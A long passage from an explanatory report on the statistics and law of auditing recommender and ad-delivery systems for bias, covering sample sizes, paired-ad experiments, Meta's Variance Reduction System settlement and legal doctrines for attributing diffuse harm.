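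A brand's token probability can differ from the probability that the model recommends it, so the auditor may still need to sample answers to learn how much the recommendations changed.

### Correlated answers and many subgroups

The sample-size formula treats every answer as independent evidence. Answers from the same account are not independent if the system personalises its results. The number of requests then has to grow by a factor called the *design effect*:

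1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of requests per account, and ρ is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between accounts.

In the earlier case, half of all accounts see the job vacancy in 12% of requests and the other half in 8%. The variance between accounts is 0.02², or 0.0004, and the total variance is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09, so ρ is 0.0044. With 50 requests per account, the design effect is 1.22, and an auditor could detect a 0.09-point shift with about 2.1 million requests per version, spread over 42,000 accounts. With 10,000 requests per account, the design effect is 45, and the auditor would need about 79 million requests per version but only 7,900 accounts. Opening accounts is often harder than sending requests, so the easiest design depends on what the platform allows.

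Testing many subgroups also makes small shifts harder to detect. If an auditor divides 1.7 million requests per version among 100 subgroups, each gets about 17,000. The auditor also needs a stricter significance level, such as 0.05/100, to keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%. Together these raise the minimum detectable effect in each subgroup from 0.09 points to about 1.4. Controlling the false discovery rate instead is less strict, but the subgroups are still just as small.

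### Groups too small to test

Some groups are so small that no result could be significant. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues worked out where this "no-power" zone begins in their 2025 paper, *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*. They test whether a group's rate of favourable decisions differs from everyone else's. For large groups, they use a standard test much like the z-test. For small ones, a computer generates many pairs of rates consistent with the data and calculates the gap between the two rates in each pair. If the middle 95% of those gaps excludes zero, they report a violation.

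When a system rejects half of all people, a group of ten needs at least nine rejections to show that it is at a disadvantage. When a system rejects 90%, even a group whose members are all rejected needs at least 35 members to show this. A fair system would reject all 35 by chance about 2.5% of the time, and would reject all of a smaller group more often. Likewise, in the invented system, where an item fails to appear in 90% of requests, a user completely barred from seeing the item would need about 35 requests to show it.

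Ferrara and colleagues compared their test with the common practice of flagging any gap over ten points, using 20 random splits each of US criminal defendant records and census data. The ten-point threshold flagged one small group of defendants in roughly half of the splits, while their test found insufficient evidence every time. In the census data, the threshold missed a statistically significant gap in a large group. In a later thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) calls the smallest disparity an audit can detect in a group of a given size the "resolution limit" of fairness. This is the same as the minimum detectable effect, and if audits published it for each group, readers could see which groups had really been examined.

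### Guessing people's race

Auditors often don't know people's race and have to guess it from names and addresses. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2025) studies how wrong guesses affect measurements of *delivery skew*, the difference between the people eligible to see an ad and the people the platform shows it to. The auditor in the paper runs two ads to the same audience at the same time and compares the Black share of the people who see each one.

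Imana and colleagues applied a standard method for guessing race to 100,000 voters in North Carolina. Of the people it labelled Black, 47% were White and 3% belonged to another group. Of those it labelled White, 14% were Black. They prove that, if the platform's skew depends on true race, errors like these always make the skew look smaller. The errors don't create skew where there is none.

Guessing people's race can make a skew much harder to detect. Suppose the true Black share is 50% for one ad and 43.5% for the other, a skew of 6.5 points. An auditor who guesses race with the North Carolina error rates would measure only about 2.2 points. Detecting a shift that looks a third as large takes about nine times as much data. With an audience of 10,000, of whom about 650 see each ad, an auditor who knew everyone's race would detect skews of 4 to 13 points that an auditor relying on guesses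 would miss.

The proof assumes that the platform's algorithm does not respond to names or neighbourhoods themselves. If it did, guesses of race based on them might not understate the skew. Imana and colleagues cite a study of Uber users in which guessed race sometimes exaggerated and sometimes understated disparities, though it could still help find their direction.

They also propose a correction, which uses known error rates to estimate how many people of each race really saw each ad. In simulations, it detected skews that the uncorrected test missed. But the correction scales up a shrunken estimate's random error along with the estimate, and the corrected test still uses the ordinary standard error, so some of the extra sensitivity may come from extra false alarms. The researchers acknowledge that they model only the expected error, not its variance. Their simulations don't show how the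 correction would perform with real ads.

### Large estimates from small audits

An audit with low power usually finds no significant difference. When it finds one, the estimate is likely to be far too large, because the estimate of a small shift can reach significance only if it includes a large random error. Gelman and Carlin call this exaggeration a *Type M* (magnitude) error. The random error can even give the estimate the wrong sign, which they call a *Type S* error.

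Their main example is a study of 2,972 people which reported that the most attractive parents were more likely to have daughters. Of their first-born children, 56% were girls, compared with 48% for everyone else. The difference was statistically significant, with a standard error of 3.3 points. But other research on the sex ratio at birth suggests that any real difference would be well under one point. Gelman and Carlin calculated what a significant result from a study of this size would mean under three assumptions:

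| True difference, in percentage points | Chance that a significant result has the wrong sign | Average exaggeration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 77 times |
| 0.3 | about 40% | 25 times |
| 1.0 | 19% | 8 times |

The paper requires the true difference to be at least two standard errors from zero, and gives the sample size needed for a difference of 0.1 percentage points as more than 500,000 parents in each group. Its formula actually gives 2 million per group, and the usual 80% power would require 3.9 million.

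An auditor who sends 1,000 requests to each version of the invented system has the same problem. The standard error is 1.3 points, so no difference smaller than 2.6 points can be significant, and the true shift is only 0.09 points. A significant result would exaggerate the shift by a factor of 35 on average and would have the wrong sign 42% of the time. If the auditor multiplied that estimate by 100 million requests a day, they would report that the bonus moves at least 2.6 million recommendations a day, when it actually moves 90,000.

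With 80% power, the average exaggeration is only 12%, and the wrong sign almost never occurs. Exaggeration becomes serious when power falls below about 50%, and wrong signs when it falls below about 10%. To calculate power, the auditor needs a plausible size for the shift from outside the study, because the study's own estimate may be exaggerated.

A reply, *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, argues that researchers would do better to test whether an effect exceeds a stated minimum. Such a test suits a regulator deciding whether a company broke a limit. Anyone estimating total harm still needs to worry about exaggeration, because the accuracy of the total depends on the accuracy of the estimated shift.

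### Why sales are harder to measure than exposure

Detecting a shift in recommendations is much easier than detecting its effect on what people spend. Lewis and Rao show how hard it is to measure effects on spending in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), using 25 experiments with online ads. In their typical campaign, ads cost 14 cents per person. If half of sales revenue is profit, the ads must raise sales by 35 cents per person to earn a 25% return. Average sales are $7 per person, but the standard deviation is $75, because most people buy nothing and a few spend a lot.

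An experiment with a million people who see the ads and a million who don't would usually detect this effect. With 100,000 in each group, the experiment would miss the effect 74% of the time, even with a more lenient significance test than the one used here. Under the usual 5% test, an 80% chance of detecting it requires about 720,000 people per group, and that only distinguishes a profitable campaign from one with no effect. The difference between a 25% return and breaking even is seven cents per person, and detecting it takes about 18 million people per group. In the published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), Lewis and Rao report that the median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide.

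The loss to users in the invented example is much harder to detect than the shift. The bonus costs users two cents in 0.09% of requests, or an average of $0.000018 per request. If the value users get from a request had a standard deviation of one dollar, the company would need about 48 billion requests per version to detect the loss directly. Collecting them would take more than two and a half years, whereas the company could detect the shift in under an hour. Usually the only practical method is to estimate the shift and the average loss per swap separately, then multiply them.

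### Pairing, replaying and pooling

Pairing can greatly reduce the data an audit needs. In the hiring experiment, the margin of error implies a standard error of about 0.18 points. Two unrelated samples of the same size would have had a standard error of about 0.30 points, and would have needed nearly three times as many applications to be equally precise. Most of the gain presumably comes from sending several applications to each job.

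Pairing, or sending identical requests to both versions, doesn't remove the randomness in the system's answers. In the invented system, every request has the same probabilities and each answer is drawn independently, so pairing estimates the shift no more precisely than sending unrelated requests to the two versions.

The company can detect the shift with fewer requests because it controls the random numbers. If it picks the winning item by adding Gumbel noise to the scores, it can replay old requests with the same noise but without the bonus. The answer then changes only in the 0.09% of requests where the bonus determined the winner. A single changed answer proves that the versions differ, and about 1,800 replayed requests have an 80% chance of producing one. A regulator with the power to demand such a replay would learn more from it than from a million ordinary requests.

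Pooling data helps an audit detect small shifts when many of them point the same way, as they did for race across the 108 employers. But it hides shifts that point in different directions, such as those employers' gaps between men and women.

### Testing while the data arrive

The usual tests require the auditor to fix the sample size in advance. An auditor who instead keeps testing until a result is significant will raise far too many false alarms. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, simulated an auditor who runs an ordinary 5% test, or a similar one, on each new batch of data until one is significant. In some cases the false-alarm rate reached about 50%.

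The researchers propose a *sequential test*, which lets the auditor check the results after every observation. Imagine a sceptic who starts with $1 and bets that a system treats two groups differently. The researchers set up the bets so that the sceptic can't expect to gain if the system treats the groups alike. The chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is then at most one in 20. The auditor can therefore track the sceptic's money after each bet, declare a difference if it reaches $20, and keep the false-alarm rate to at most 5%.

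For the job vacancy, the auditor could pair each man's request with a woman's. If the vacancy appears only for the man, the sceptic's money grows by 22%. If it appears only for the woman, the money shrinks by 22%, and otherwise it stays the same. When men see the vacancy in 12% of requests and women in 8%, the sceptic reaches $20 after roughly 700 pairs on average. A fixed test with 80% power, which misses the gap one time in five, needs about 880 pairs. The 22% stake is best for these rates, which a real auditor wouldn't know. Chugg and colleagues therefore use a rule that adjusts the stake as results come in, but reaching $20 then takes longer.

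A sequential test can find large shifts early and keep running after a company updates its system. It doesn't make small shifts much easier to find, because the expected number of observations still grows at least in proportion to 1/δ². Even with the ideal stake, detecting the invented bonus would take about 1.3 million pairs on average.

### Many weak signals

A platform might favour a few hundred items out of a million, each by too little to detect individually. Donoho and Jin developed a method for such cases in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (2004). It builds on the statistician John Tukey's story of a young psychologist who runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would be expected to produce 12.5.

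Tukey suggested testing whether the number of significant results is itself larger than chance would produce:

HC = √N × (fraction significant − 0.05) / √(0.05 × 0.95)

Here N is the number of tests. A score of 2 or more suggests some effects are real, but the psychologist's score is −0.43. Donoho and Jin calculate the score at many significance levels, not only 5%, and take the largest. This requires a cut-off higher than 2, because the largest of many scores is often high by chance.

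In a later review, *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014), Donoho and Jin simulated a million tests in which one in a thousand had a true effect of two standard errors. Correcting for a million tests raises the threshold to more than five standard errors, and most of the time none of the thousand real effects would reach it. But chance should produce about 233 results above 3.5 standard errors, and the real effects add about 67 more. That excess is more than four times the typical random variation, so it is good evidence that some of the effects are real.

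Higher criticism tests whether some items have shifted but doesn't identify which ones. Its advantage over methods that look for individual extremes is greatest when the number of affected items is between roughly the fourth root and the square root of the total, which is about 32 to 1,000 items in a million. If the effects are too rare or too weak, every method fails.

The method also depends on accurate p-values. When Donoho and Jin applied it to data on gene activity, they first had to rescale the scores, because scores for genes with no effect often don't follow the theoretical distribution. Audits of recommendations could have a similar problem, since items compete for the same places and the tests therefore aren't independent. A small error in every p-value could look like hundreds of weak signals.

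### Showing that a shift is small

An auditor who sends 1,000 requests to each version and finds no significant difference has learned very little. The 95% confidence interval extends 2.6 points on either side of the measured difference, so the result is consistent with shifts far larger than the one in the invented example. By contrast, Vohra and Ravikiran's finding of no significant racial gap was informative because their interval ruled out gaps much larger than half a point.

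To conclude that a shift is small, the auditor needs an *equivalence test*. An ordinary test assumes that there is no shift and looks for evidence against that assumption. An equivalence test assumes that the shift is at least as large as a stated margin, and looks for evidence that it is smaller. In the standard version, the auditor can declare the two versions equivalent if the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the margin. If there is truly no shift, 80% power requires

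n = 8.56 × 2p(1 − p) / margin²

For an item that appears in 10% of answers, an audit needs about 62,000 requests per version for a margin of half a percentage point, and about 1.9 million for a margin of 0.09 percentage points.

A company that passes an audit whenever an ordinary test finds nothing has a reason to pay for as little data as possible. Requiring an equivalence test instead gives the company a reason to provide more data or better access, because a small audit will fail it. The equivalence test is therefore clearly better for audits that companies commission themselves.

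Chugg and colleagues also adapted their sequential test to a tolerance. The sceptic splits the money between two bets, one for each group, that its rate is higher than the other's by more than the tolerance. This can prove that a gap is too large, but failing to prove it doesn't show that the gap is acceptable, so it isn't an equivalence test. Either kind of test takes longer the closer the true gap is to the tolerance. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) reports that audits of systems near the tolerance often reached no verdict within a realistic number of requests.

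The margin should depend on how much harm is acceptable, which statistics can't determine. In the invented example, each swap costs users two cents, so a margin of half a point would allow losses of up to $10,000 a day, and a margin of 0.09 points would allow up to $1,800.

### When more data stops helping

With a day's log for each version, the invented company can detect a shift of 0.012 points. At that scale, almost any two groups of requests show a statistically significant difference, because one contains slightly more mobile users or was collected slightly later in the day. Ferrara and colleagues treat any significant gap as a violation, which works poorly here because a large enough platform would violate the standard with every group. An operator has to compare the size of the gap with a margin chosen in advance, as in an equivalence test.

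The more serious problem is bias, meaning an error that doesn't average out. Suppose the company's software fails to record 1% of the favoured item's appearances. The item's measured probability falls from 10.09% to 9.99%, just below the 10% expected without the bonus, so the data no longer show the bonus's effect. Using a year of logs instead of a day's would narrow the confidence interval but leave the bias unchanged. Even a bias of 0.01 percentage points matters more than sampling error once each version has received about 18 million requests.

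Companies are especially likely to misjudge an effect when they compare groups they didn't choose at random. Lewis and Rao give the example of an ad that costs half a cent to show and earns $30 from each extra customer, so it breaks even if one in 6,000 viewers buys because of it. If the people who see the ad were already 10 percentage points more likely to buy, that difference would be 600 times the ad's effect. Even if viewers had a 5.5% chance of buying anyway and non-viewers had a 5% chance, the difference would be 30 times the ad's effect.

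The company can check for bias by running an *A/A test*, in which it randomly assigns users to two groups and gives both the same system. Any difference beyond sampling error must come from the way it assigns users or records results. The test would not detect the missing records in the invented log if they affected both groups equally, so the company also needs to compare its logs with what users saw. An outsider who sends 1.7 million requests to each version and records the answers directly has a standard error of 0.03 points, and would usually get a more accurate estimate than a company with billions of faulty records.

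## Attributing a shift to a cause and a harm to a shift

Even a precise measurement of a shift does not establish what caused it or which losses would not have happened without it. The platform's ranking, an advertiser's choices and the users' own habits can all produce the same numbers. Good evidence about the cause may be of little help in identifying the losses.

### The answer depends on the baseline

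With its bonus of 0.01, the favoured item in the invented system appears in 10.09% of requests. Suppose the bonus was 0.02 in an earlier release and the engineers have since halved it. There are then at least three defensible ways to describe the current system's effect on the item.

| Baseline | Item's probability | Shift, in points | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 10.00% | +0.09 | the scores |
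| Newest-first feed | 12.00% | −1.91 | ranking by score instead of by date |
| Previous release | 10.18% | −0.09 | the latest update |

The previous release is the right comparison for an engineer checking whether an update did damage, but this comparison misses any bias the old release already had. Here, it makes a system that still favours the item appear to disfavour it. Comparison with random order reveals favouritism among equally good items, but random order is a poor standard when items differ in quality, because a good ranking will then be far from random.

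For delivery skew in advertising, the usual baseline is the eligible audience, meaning the people who fit the advertiser's targeting. But an auditor can choose a different population, sometimes with good reason. Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, worked with a US state agency that advertised help for small businesses on Google Search. The agency wanted its ads to reach men and women equally, in line with the state's population. Against that baseline, the ads had gone too often to users whom Google labelled male.

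This baseline suits the agency, which cares about who hears of its grants. But it can't show that Google's algorithm caused the skew, because search ads go to people who search for particular words, and more men than women may have searched for them. Corpus and Koenecke list three common causes of skew: the platform's predictions of relevance, competition from other advertisers, and real differences in how often groups respond to ads. Google also had no gender label for some users, who are probably not a random sample of the public.

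To claim that a company did harm, an auditor needs a baseline that the company could have adopted instead and a reason to think it should have. The auditor can use statistics to measure the shift from each possible baseline, but has to choose between the baselines on other grounds.

### Paired ads

In March 2019 the US housing department charged Facebook with discrimination in housing ads. Facebook replied that the department had "no evidence" that its delivery system contributed to discrimination. The following month, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) presented such evidence in *Discrimination through optimization*.

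They bought ads like any other customer, for a little over $8,500 in all. The basic method was to send several ads to the same audience with the same targeting and change one thing. If the ads then reached different people, the targeting couldn't be the reason.

Changing only an ad's budget shifted its audience from over 55% male on a very low budget to under 45% male on a high one. This is probably because other advertisers compete harder for women, so a low bidder reaches mostly men. Changing the content had a much larger effect. Ads about bodybuilding could reach audiences over 80% male, and ads about cosmetics could reach audiences over 90% female.

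Ali and colleagues tested whether users' reactions to ads could explain which audiences Facebook showed them to. They made stereotypically male and female pictures more than 98% transparent, so that a person saw a blank white square but software could still read the image. The male and female versions still reached significantly different audiences. Viewers couldn't tell the pictures apart, so their reactions can't explain the difference, and Facebook's software was probably classifying the pictures itself.

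The researchers then ran ads for real jobs and homes. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber job ads, 85% female for supermarket cashier ads, and 75% Black for taxi job ads. These figures cover only the researchers' own ads, not job ads in general.

A platform could still defend such results by saying that more men are qualified to cut timber. US employment law lets employers prefer people who meet the genuine requirements of a job. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) addressed this defence by advertising pairs of jobs that need similar qualifications at companies whose workforces differ in gender balance. One pair was for delivery drivers at Domino's, where most drivers are men, and at Instacart, a grocery service where most are women.

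| Possible source of a skew | How the paired design deals with it |
|---|---|
| The advertiser's targeting | Both ads have the same audience and settings |
| Who is online, and what rivals bid | Both ads run at the same time |
| Qualifications | Both jobs have similar requirements |

If the Domino's ad still reaches more men than the Instacart ad, the platform is responding to something other than ability to do the job. Imana and colleagues found such skews on Facebook. They found no significant skew on LinkedIn, but that does not show there was none.

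The design only partly controls for one source of skew. If women click more often on the grocery ad, an advertiser who asks the platform for clicks is in effect asking for a female audience without knowing it. Imana and colleagues take no position on whether the advertiser or the platform would then be liable. Paired ads can trace the skew to the platform's handling of the ad, which is about as far as an outsider can get, but they can't show which part of the algorithm causes it.

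### Causes that overlap

When two causes interact, their separate effects may not add up to the total shift. Suppose an ad would normally reach an audience that is 50% male. A low budget alone raises this to 55%, a picture of a bodybuilder alone raises it to 60%, and both together raise it to 70%. Removing the picture would lower the male share by 15 points and removing the low budget would lower it by 10, which adds up to 25 points, although the total shift is only 20.

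The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, avoids this by averaging each cause's contribution over the possible orders in which the causes arrive. The picture adds 10 points if it comes first and 15 if it comes second, so its share is 12.5. The budget adds 5 if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, so its share is 7.5, and the total is 20. These shares are a poor guide to blame because the formula doesn't account for what each party knew. The platform may know how its auction treats low budgets while the advertiser does not.

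### Separating YouTube from its users

The problem is harder with a video recommender, because it learns from the people who use it. If someone watches a lot of partisan videos, the recommender may have led them to those videos, or they may have sought them out. Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) used automated accounts to separate these two explanations in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*.

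Several bots first watched the same sequence of videos that a real person had watched, so that YouTube would treat them all as that person. One bot then kept copying the person's actual choices, while the others followed a fixed rule, such as always picking a video from the list of recommendations. The difference between the first bot and the others estimates what the person's own choices added to what the recommender offered.

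On average, the bots that relied only on recommendations watched less partisan content than the real people had. The gap was widest for the heaviest consumers of partisan videos. In a second experiment, bots with a partisan history switched to moderate videos. The recommendations beside each video lost their partisan slant after about 30 videos, but the homepage changed more slowly.

The results are good evidence that YouTube's recommender was not pulling these users toward partisan videos at the time of the study, which came after the company changed its algorithm in 2019. They don't show what people would watch without a recommender, because the histories the bots copied already included videos YouTube had recommended. Years of recommendations may have helped form the tastes that the study counts as the user's own. A different baseline, such as people who had never used the recommender,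 might give a different result, but such people would be hard to find.

### Meta's housing ads

The case against Meta, formerly Facebook, is the most complete example of an attempt to find a delivery skew, attribute it and correct it. The Justice Department sued in June 2022, alleging that Meta used data related to users' sex and race to predict which ads they would find relevant, and that this opened a gap between the people eligible to see a housing ad and the people who saw it. The two sides settled at once. Under the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing, paid the maximum legal penalty of $115,054, and agreed to build a system that would narrow the gap.

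#### How the system works

The Variance Reduction System changes Meta's bids on an advertiser's behalf. Each time Meta has space for an ad, it runs an auction in which every competing ad has a total value:

total value = bid × estimated chance that the user acts + quality score

A hypothetical housing ad with a bid of 1.00, a 2% chance of a click and a quality score of 0.01 has a total value of 1.00 × 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.03. If the ad has reached too few women, the system can multiply its bid by 1.5 when the next user resembles the people the ad has missed. This raises the total value to 0.04, and the ad may win an auction it would have lost.

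To measure the gap, which the settlement calls *variance*, Meta takes the difference between each group's share of the eligible audience and its share of the ad's showings, adds up these differences, and halves the total. If the eligible audience is half men and half women and 60% of the showings go to men, the variance is (10 + 10) / 2, or 10 points. Closing the gap would mean moving 10 of every 100 showings from men to women.

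The settlement measures the eligible audience by weighting each person by the number of ads of any kind that Meta showed them in the last 30 days. Suppose there are as many eligible women as men, but the women see twice as many ads. The baseline is then two-thirds women. If 60% of an ad's showings went to women, their share would be 10 points too high by head count but about 7 points too low by the settlement's measure. The weighting makes sense for finding out what the auction does, because people who use Facebook more have more chances to see any ad, but it makes less sense for finding out who heard about a home.

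#### What the reviewer checked

The targets applied to the share of housing ads with a low variance, and they rose in stages. A consulting firm, Guidehouse, verified compliance. Meta proposed the firm and paid it, with the department's consent. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) covers January to April 2024, and Guidehouse's first report gives the earlier figures. For ads with more than 1,000 showings, they were:

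| Variance | First report: target | First report: result | Early 2024: target | Early 2024: result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10 points or less | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.5% |
| Sex, 5 points or less | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 87.5% |
| Race, 10 points or less | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 82.9% |
| Race, 5 points or less | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 64.3% |

Meta met every target, and Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's exactly. But Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta supplied for each ad, so the match is less reassuring than it sounds. Guidehouse also found that a software error had made some samples of the eligible audience too small, and that Meta had left some ads out of the calculation because their advertisers had selected more than one category. It concluded that neither problem was large enough to change whether Meta met its targets.

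A 10-point variance is also a generous limit. Men receive exactly 60% of the showings of the invented job vacancy, which the system shows in 12% of men's requests and 8% of women's. The vacancy would meet the 10-point limit, although it fails the four-fifths rule.

A more serious problem is that the table gives the share of ads that passed but no baseline for how many would have passed without the new system, so it can't establish the system's effect.

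#### What outsiders found

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, made the missing comparison. They ran 36 pairs of identical ads, spending $20 on each ad. In each pair, they declared one as a housing ad, which switches the system on, but not the other. Labelling a real housing ad as something else would break Meta's rules, so they used ads for hair products, golf, colleges, insurance and financial services.

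The system worked by its own measure, lowering the variance for race from above 10 points to below 10 in all 18 tests, and to below 5 in 15 of them. The variance for sex needed little correction, because it was below 5 points for 15 of 18 ads even without the system.

One weakness is that Imana and colleagues couldn't see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it from the average delivery of the ads that had the system switched on. The delivery of those ads was bound to be fairly close to its own average. The finding still holds, because very different ads wouldn't have had such similar audiences unless something was making those audiences alike.

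Switching the system on cut the number of people an ad reached by 9.8% on average and raised the cost of reaching each thousand by 12.0%. In four of six comparisons with the hair product ad, both groups lost reach, so the gap closed partly by "levelling down". The settlement permits this because it limits the difference between groups but sets no minimum for the total.

It also counts showings instead of people. In an example from the evaluation, an algorithm that shows an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has a variance of zero. Because the targets count ads equally, Meta could also have met them without changing its largest campaigns. In a sample of political ads, the largest 19% had about 79% of all showings. There is no evidence that Meta did this, but the reviewer's totals for each ad could have been used to check.

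Meta had voluntarily extended the system from housing ads to ads for jobs and credit. Meta (2023) described the goal as the same for all three. In the tests, however, the hair product ad's audience was 43–44% Black when the ad was declared as housing and 55–60% Black when it was declared as employment or credit. The employment and credit figures are close to the 60–65% it reached with no declaration.

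Imana and colleagues also tried splitting the $20 into four $5 campaigns, for Black men, Black women, White men and White women. In most comparisons this reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost per person. Housing advertisers can't do this themselves because Meta forbids them to choose an audience by gender, so Meta would have to do it for them. On Google, Corpus and Koenecke used a similar split for the state agency's ads and added a campaign that could reach the unlabelled users. This combination reduced the skew and cost less than running only the campaigns for men and women.

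#### After June 2026

Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. Neither Meta nor the Justice Department seems to have announced what would happen to the Variance Reduction System afterwards, and it is unclear whether it still runs. The Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc*, last updated in January 2025, lists five reviewer's reports, the last from late 2024. Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, a page for developers updated in May 2026, sets out the limits on targeting but doesn't mention the system. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' policies, found no substantive change in one of Meta's pages for advertisers between late June and 1 August. The limits on targeting have probably survived, but that isn't evidence about delivery. Anyone with an advertising account could test delivery by repeating the paired experiment,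 at $40 a pair.

As federal agencies abandon disparate-impact cases, the next test of Meta's ad delivery is a private lawsuit. The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, sued Meta in Washington, D.C. in February 2025 under the city's human rights and consumer protection laws. The suit alleges that Meta steers for-profit college ads to Black users and public college ads to white users, according to *ERC Wins Motion to Dismiss Lawsuit Challenging Meta for Discrimination in Advertising* by the Washington Lawyers' Committee, whose lawyers represent the group. In July 2025, the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let the case proceed. The court called such steering "archetypal" discrimination, Brody (2025) reports in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, but at that stage it had to decide only whether the allegations, if true,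 would break the law.

### The share of outcomes that a shift caused

The settlement with Meta could be reached without identifying anyone who had missed out on a home, but a person who sues for compensation has to show that they missed out because of the shift. The *attributable fraction*, the share of observed outcomes that would not have occurred without the shift, shows how hard that can be.

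Suppose that an outcome has probability p₀ under the baseline and p₁ with the shift. Over N occasions, about N × p₁ outcomes occur, and N × p₀ would have occurred anyway. Dividing the excess by the number that occur gives

attributable fraction = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = 1 − p₀/p₁

For the favoured item this is 1 − 0.1000/0.1009, or about 0.9%. If a user was recommended the item and lost two cents, there is a 0.9% chance that the bonus caused the loss, because 99.1% of these recommendations would have been made without it.

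In a civil case, the claimant normally has to show that the defendant more probably than not caused the loss. The attributable fraction passes 50% only when the shift more than doubles the probability of the outcome. In the invented system, a bonus of 0.81 doubles the probability, giving the favoured item a fifth of all recommendations. With a smaller bonus, no user can prove that the bonus caused a given recommendation, although the total of $1,800 a day can be calculated almost exactly from the company's logs.

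#### A different outcome, a different fraction

The result depends on which outcome is measured. Each user has 50 chances to see the job vacancy, so a small shift in the chance of seeing it on each request can become a large shift in the chance of never seeing it.

| Outcome | Baseline | With the shift | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The favoured item appears | 10% | 10.09% | 0.9% |
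| A user never sees the vacancy, after a drop to 9.9% for everyone | 0.52% | 0.54% | 5.4% |
| A woman never sees the vacancy, after a drop to 8% for women | 0.52% | 1.55% | 67% |

A woman in the last row could show that the shift probably kept her from seeing the vacancy, but she would still have to show that she would have applied and got the job.

Whether a user can prove she was affected also depends on the period her claim covers. A user who makes ten requests a day has about a 96% chance of receiving at least one altered recommendation in a year, so she could easily prove that the bonus had probably affected her at some point, but she would be suing over seven cents. The nine other providers have a stronger factual case than any user, because each loses 10,000 recommendations every day. With the company's logs, each could prove a loss of about $182,500 a year. The harder part would be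 showing that the bonus was unlawful.

#### Net and gross

The formula counts only the net excess. In the invented system this equals the gross figure, because the bonus only moves recommendations toward one item. A real update might put an item into a million requests and take it out of 910,000 others. The excess would still be 90,000, but the update would have caused about 10% of the item's recommendations. The attributable fraction is therefore a lower bound on the share of recommendations that a change caused. GPT-5.4-mini's judgements of résumés also had many reversals that mostly cancelled out, leaving an average gap near zero. Replaying old requests with the same random numbers would give the gross figure, which can't be worked out from ordinary samples of the two versions.

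### Compensation for a lost chance

Courts have sometimes dealt with uncertain causes by compensating people for a lost chance. In the English case of *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), an actress was one of 50 finalists in a contest for 12 theatrical jobs. The organiser failed to give her a fair opportunity to attend the final selection. Nobody could know whether she would have won, but the Court of Appeal upheld an award of £100 for the chance she had lost.

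American courts have used the idea mostly in medical cases. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), a late diagnosis of lung cancer had cut a patient's chance of surviving five years from 39% to 25%. He would probably have died even with a timely diagnosis, so under the ordinary rule the clinic would have owed nothing, even if it had been careless. The Supreme Court of Washington let the claim go ahead. Under the version Massachusetts adopted in 2008, if a patient's chance of survival fell by 14 percentage points, the damages would be 14% of those for a death.

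In the invented example, each person who received the favoured item would get 0.9% of two cents. Over 10.09 million recommendations, that comes to about $1,800 a day, which is the harm the bonus caused. Under the ordinary rule, the company would pay nothing. If the fraction were 60% instead of 0.9%, the company would have to pay everyone in full, including the 40% it hadn't harmed. The best argument for proportional compensation is that it gets the total right in both cases.

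Sending ten million payments of a fiftieth of a cent would cost more than the payments are worth, but a class action or a fine could collect the total without dividing it up. A more serious objection is that anyone exposed to a risk could claim compensation, even if no harm followed. Courts have mostly limited the doctrine to medical negligence because they fear this.

Some judges also doubt that a past chance is something a person can lose. In *Hotson v East Berkshire* (1987), a hospital failed to treat a boy's injured hip promptly, and the trial judge put the lost chance of recovery at 25%. The House of Lords refused compensation for that chance because the fall had probably damaged the hip beyond repair before he reached the hospital. On this view, the 25% reflected the doctors' uncertainty, and the boy had lost either everything or nothing through the delay. The argument is weaker for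 a recommender that draws its results at random, because a user whose chance of seeing a vacancy falls from 10% to 8% has literally lost a chance, as the actress had.

### Liability by market share

Sometimes it's clear that someone was injured but not who caused it. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the claimant had developed a tumour that she blamed on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. Many companies had made DES to the same formula, and she couldn't identify which one had supplied her mother. The Supreme Court of California let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug. Each would pay in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it couldn't have supplied her mother.

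Someone who uses five job sites and never hears of a vacancy is in a similar position if all five shift their results the same way. But market share is a crude measure of how much harm each site did. Suppose that one site handles 80 million requests a day with a shift of 0.0009, and another handles 20 million with a shift of 0.0036. Each shift changes 72,000 recommendations a day, yet under the rule the first site would pay four times as much as the second. This problem was smaller for DES because its makers all sold the same drug. Several state courts still rejected the rule, reasoning that it makes companies pay for injuries they may not have caused.

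The rule also depends on a known injury. In the diffuse case the company is usually known but the victims aren't, the reverse of the problem in *Sindell*. The legal scholar David Rosenberg proposed in 1984 that companies responsible for mass exposure to a danger should pay everyone exposed in proportion to the risk the companies had added. His proposal combines the two doctrines and fits a recommender better than either. It would also require a reliable estimate of a very small shift from an agreed baseline, which neither the actress nor the cancer patient had to produce.
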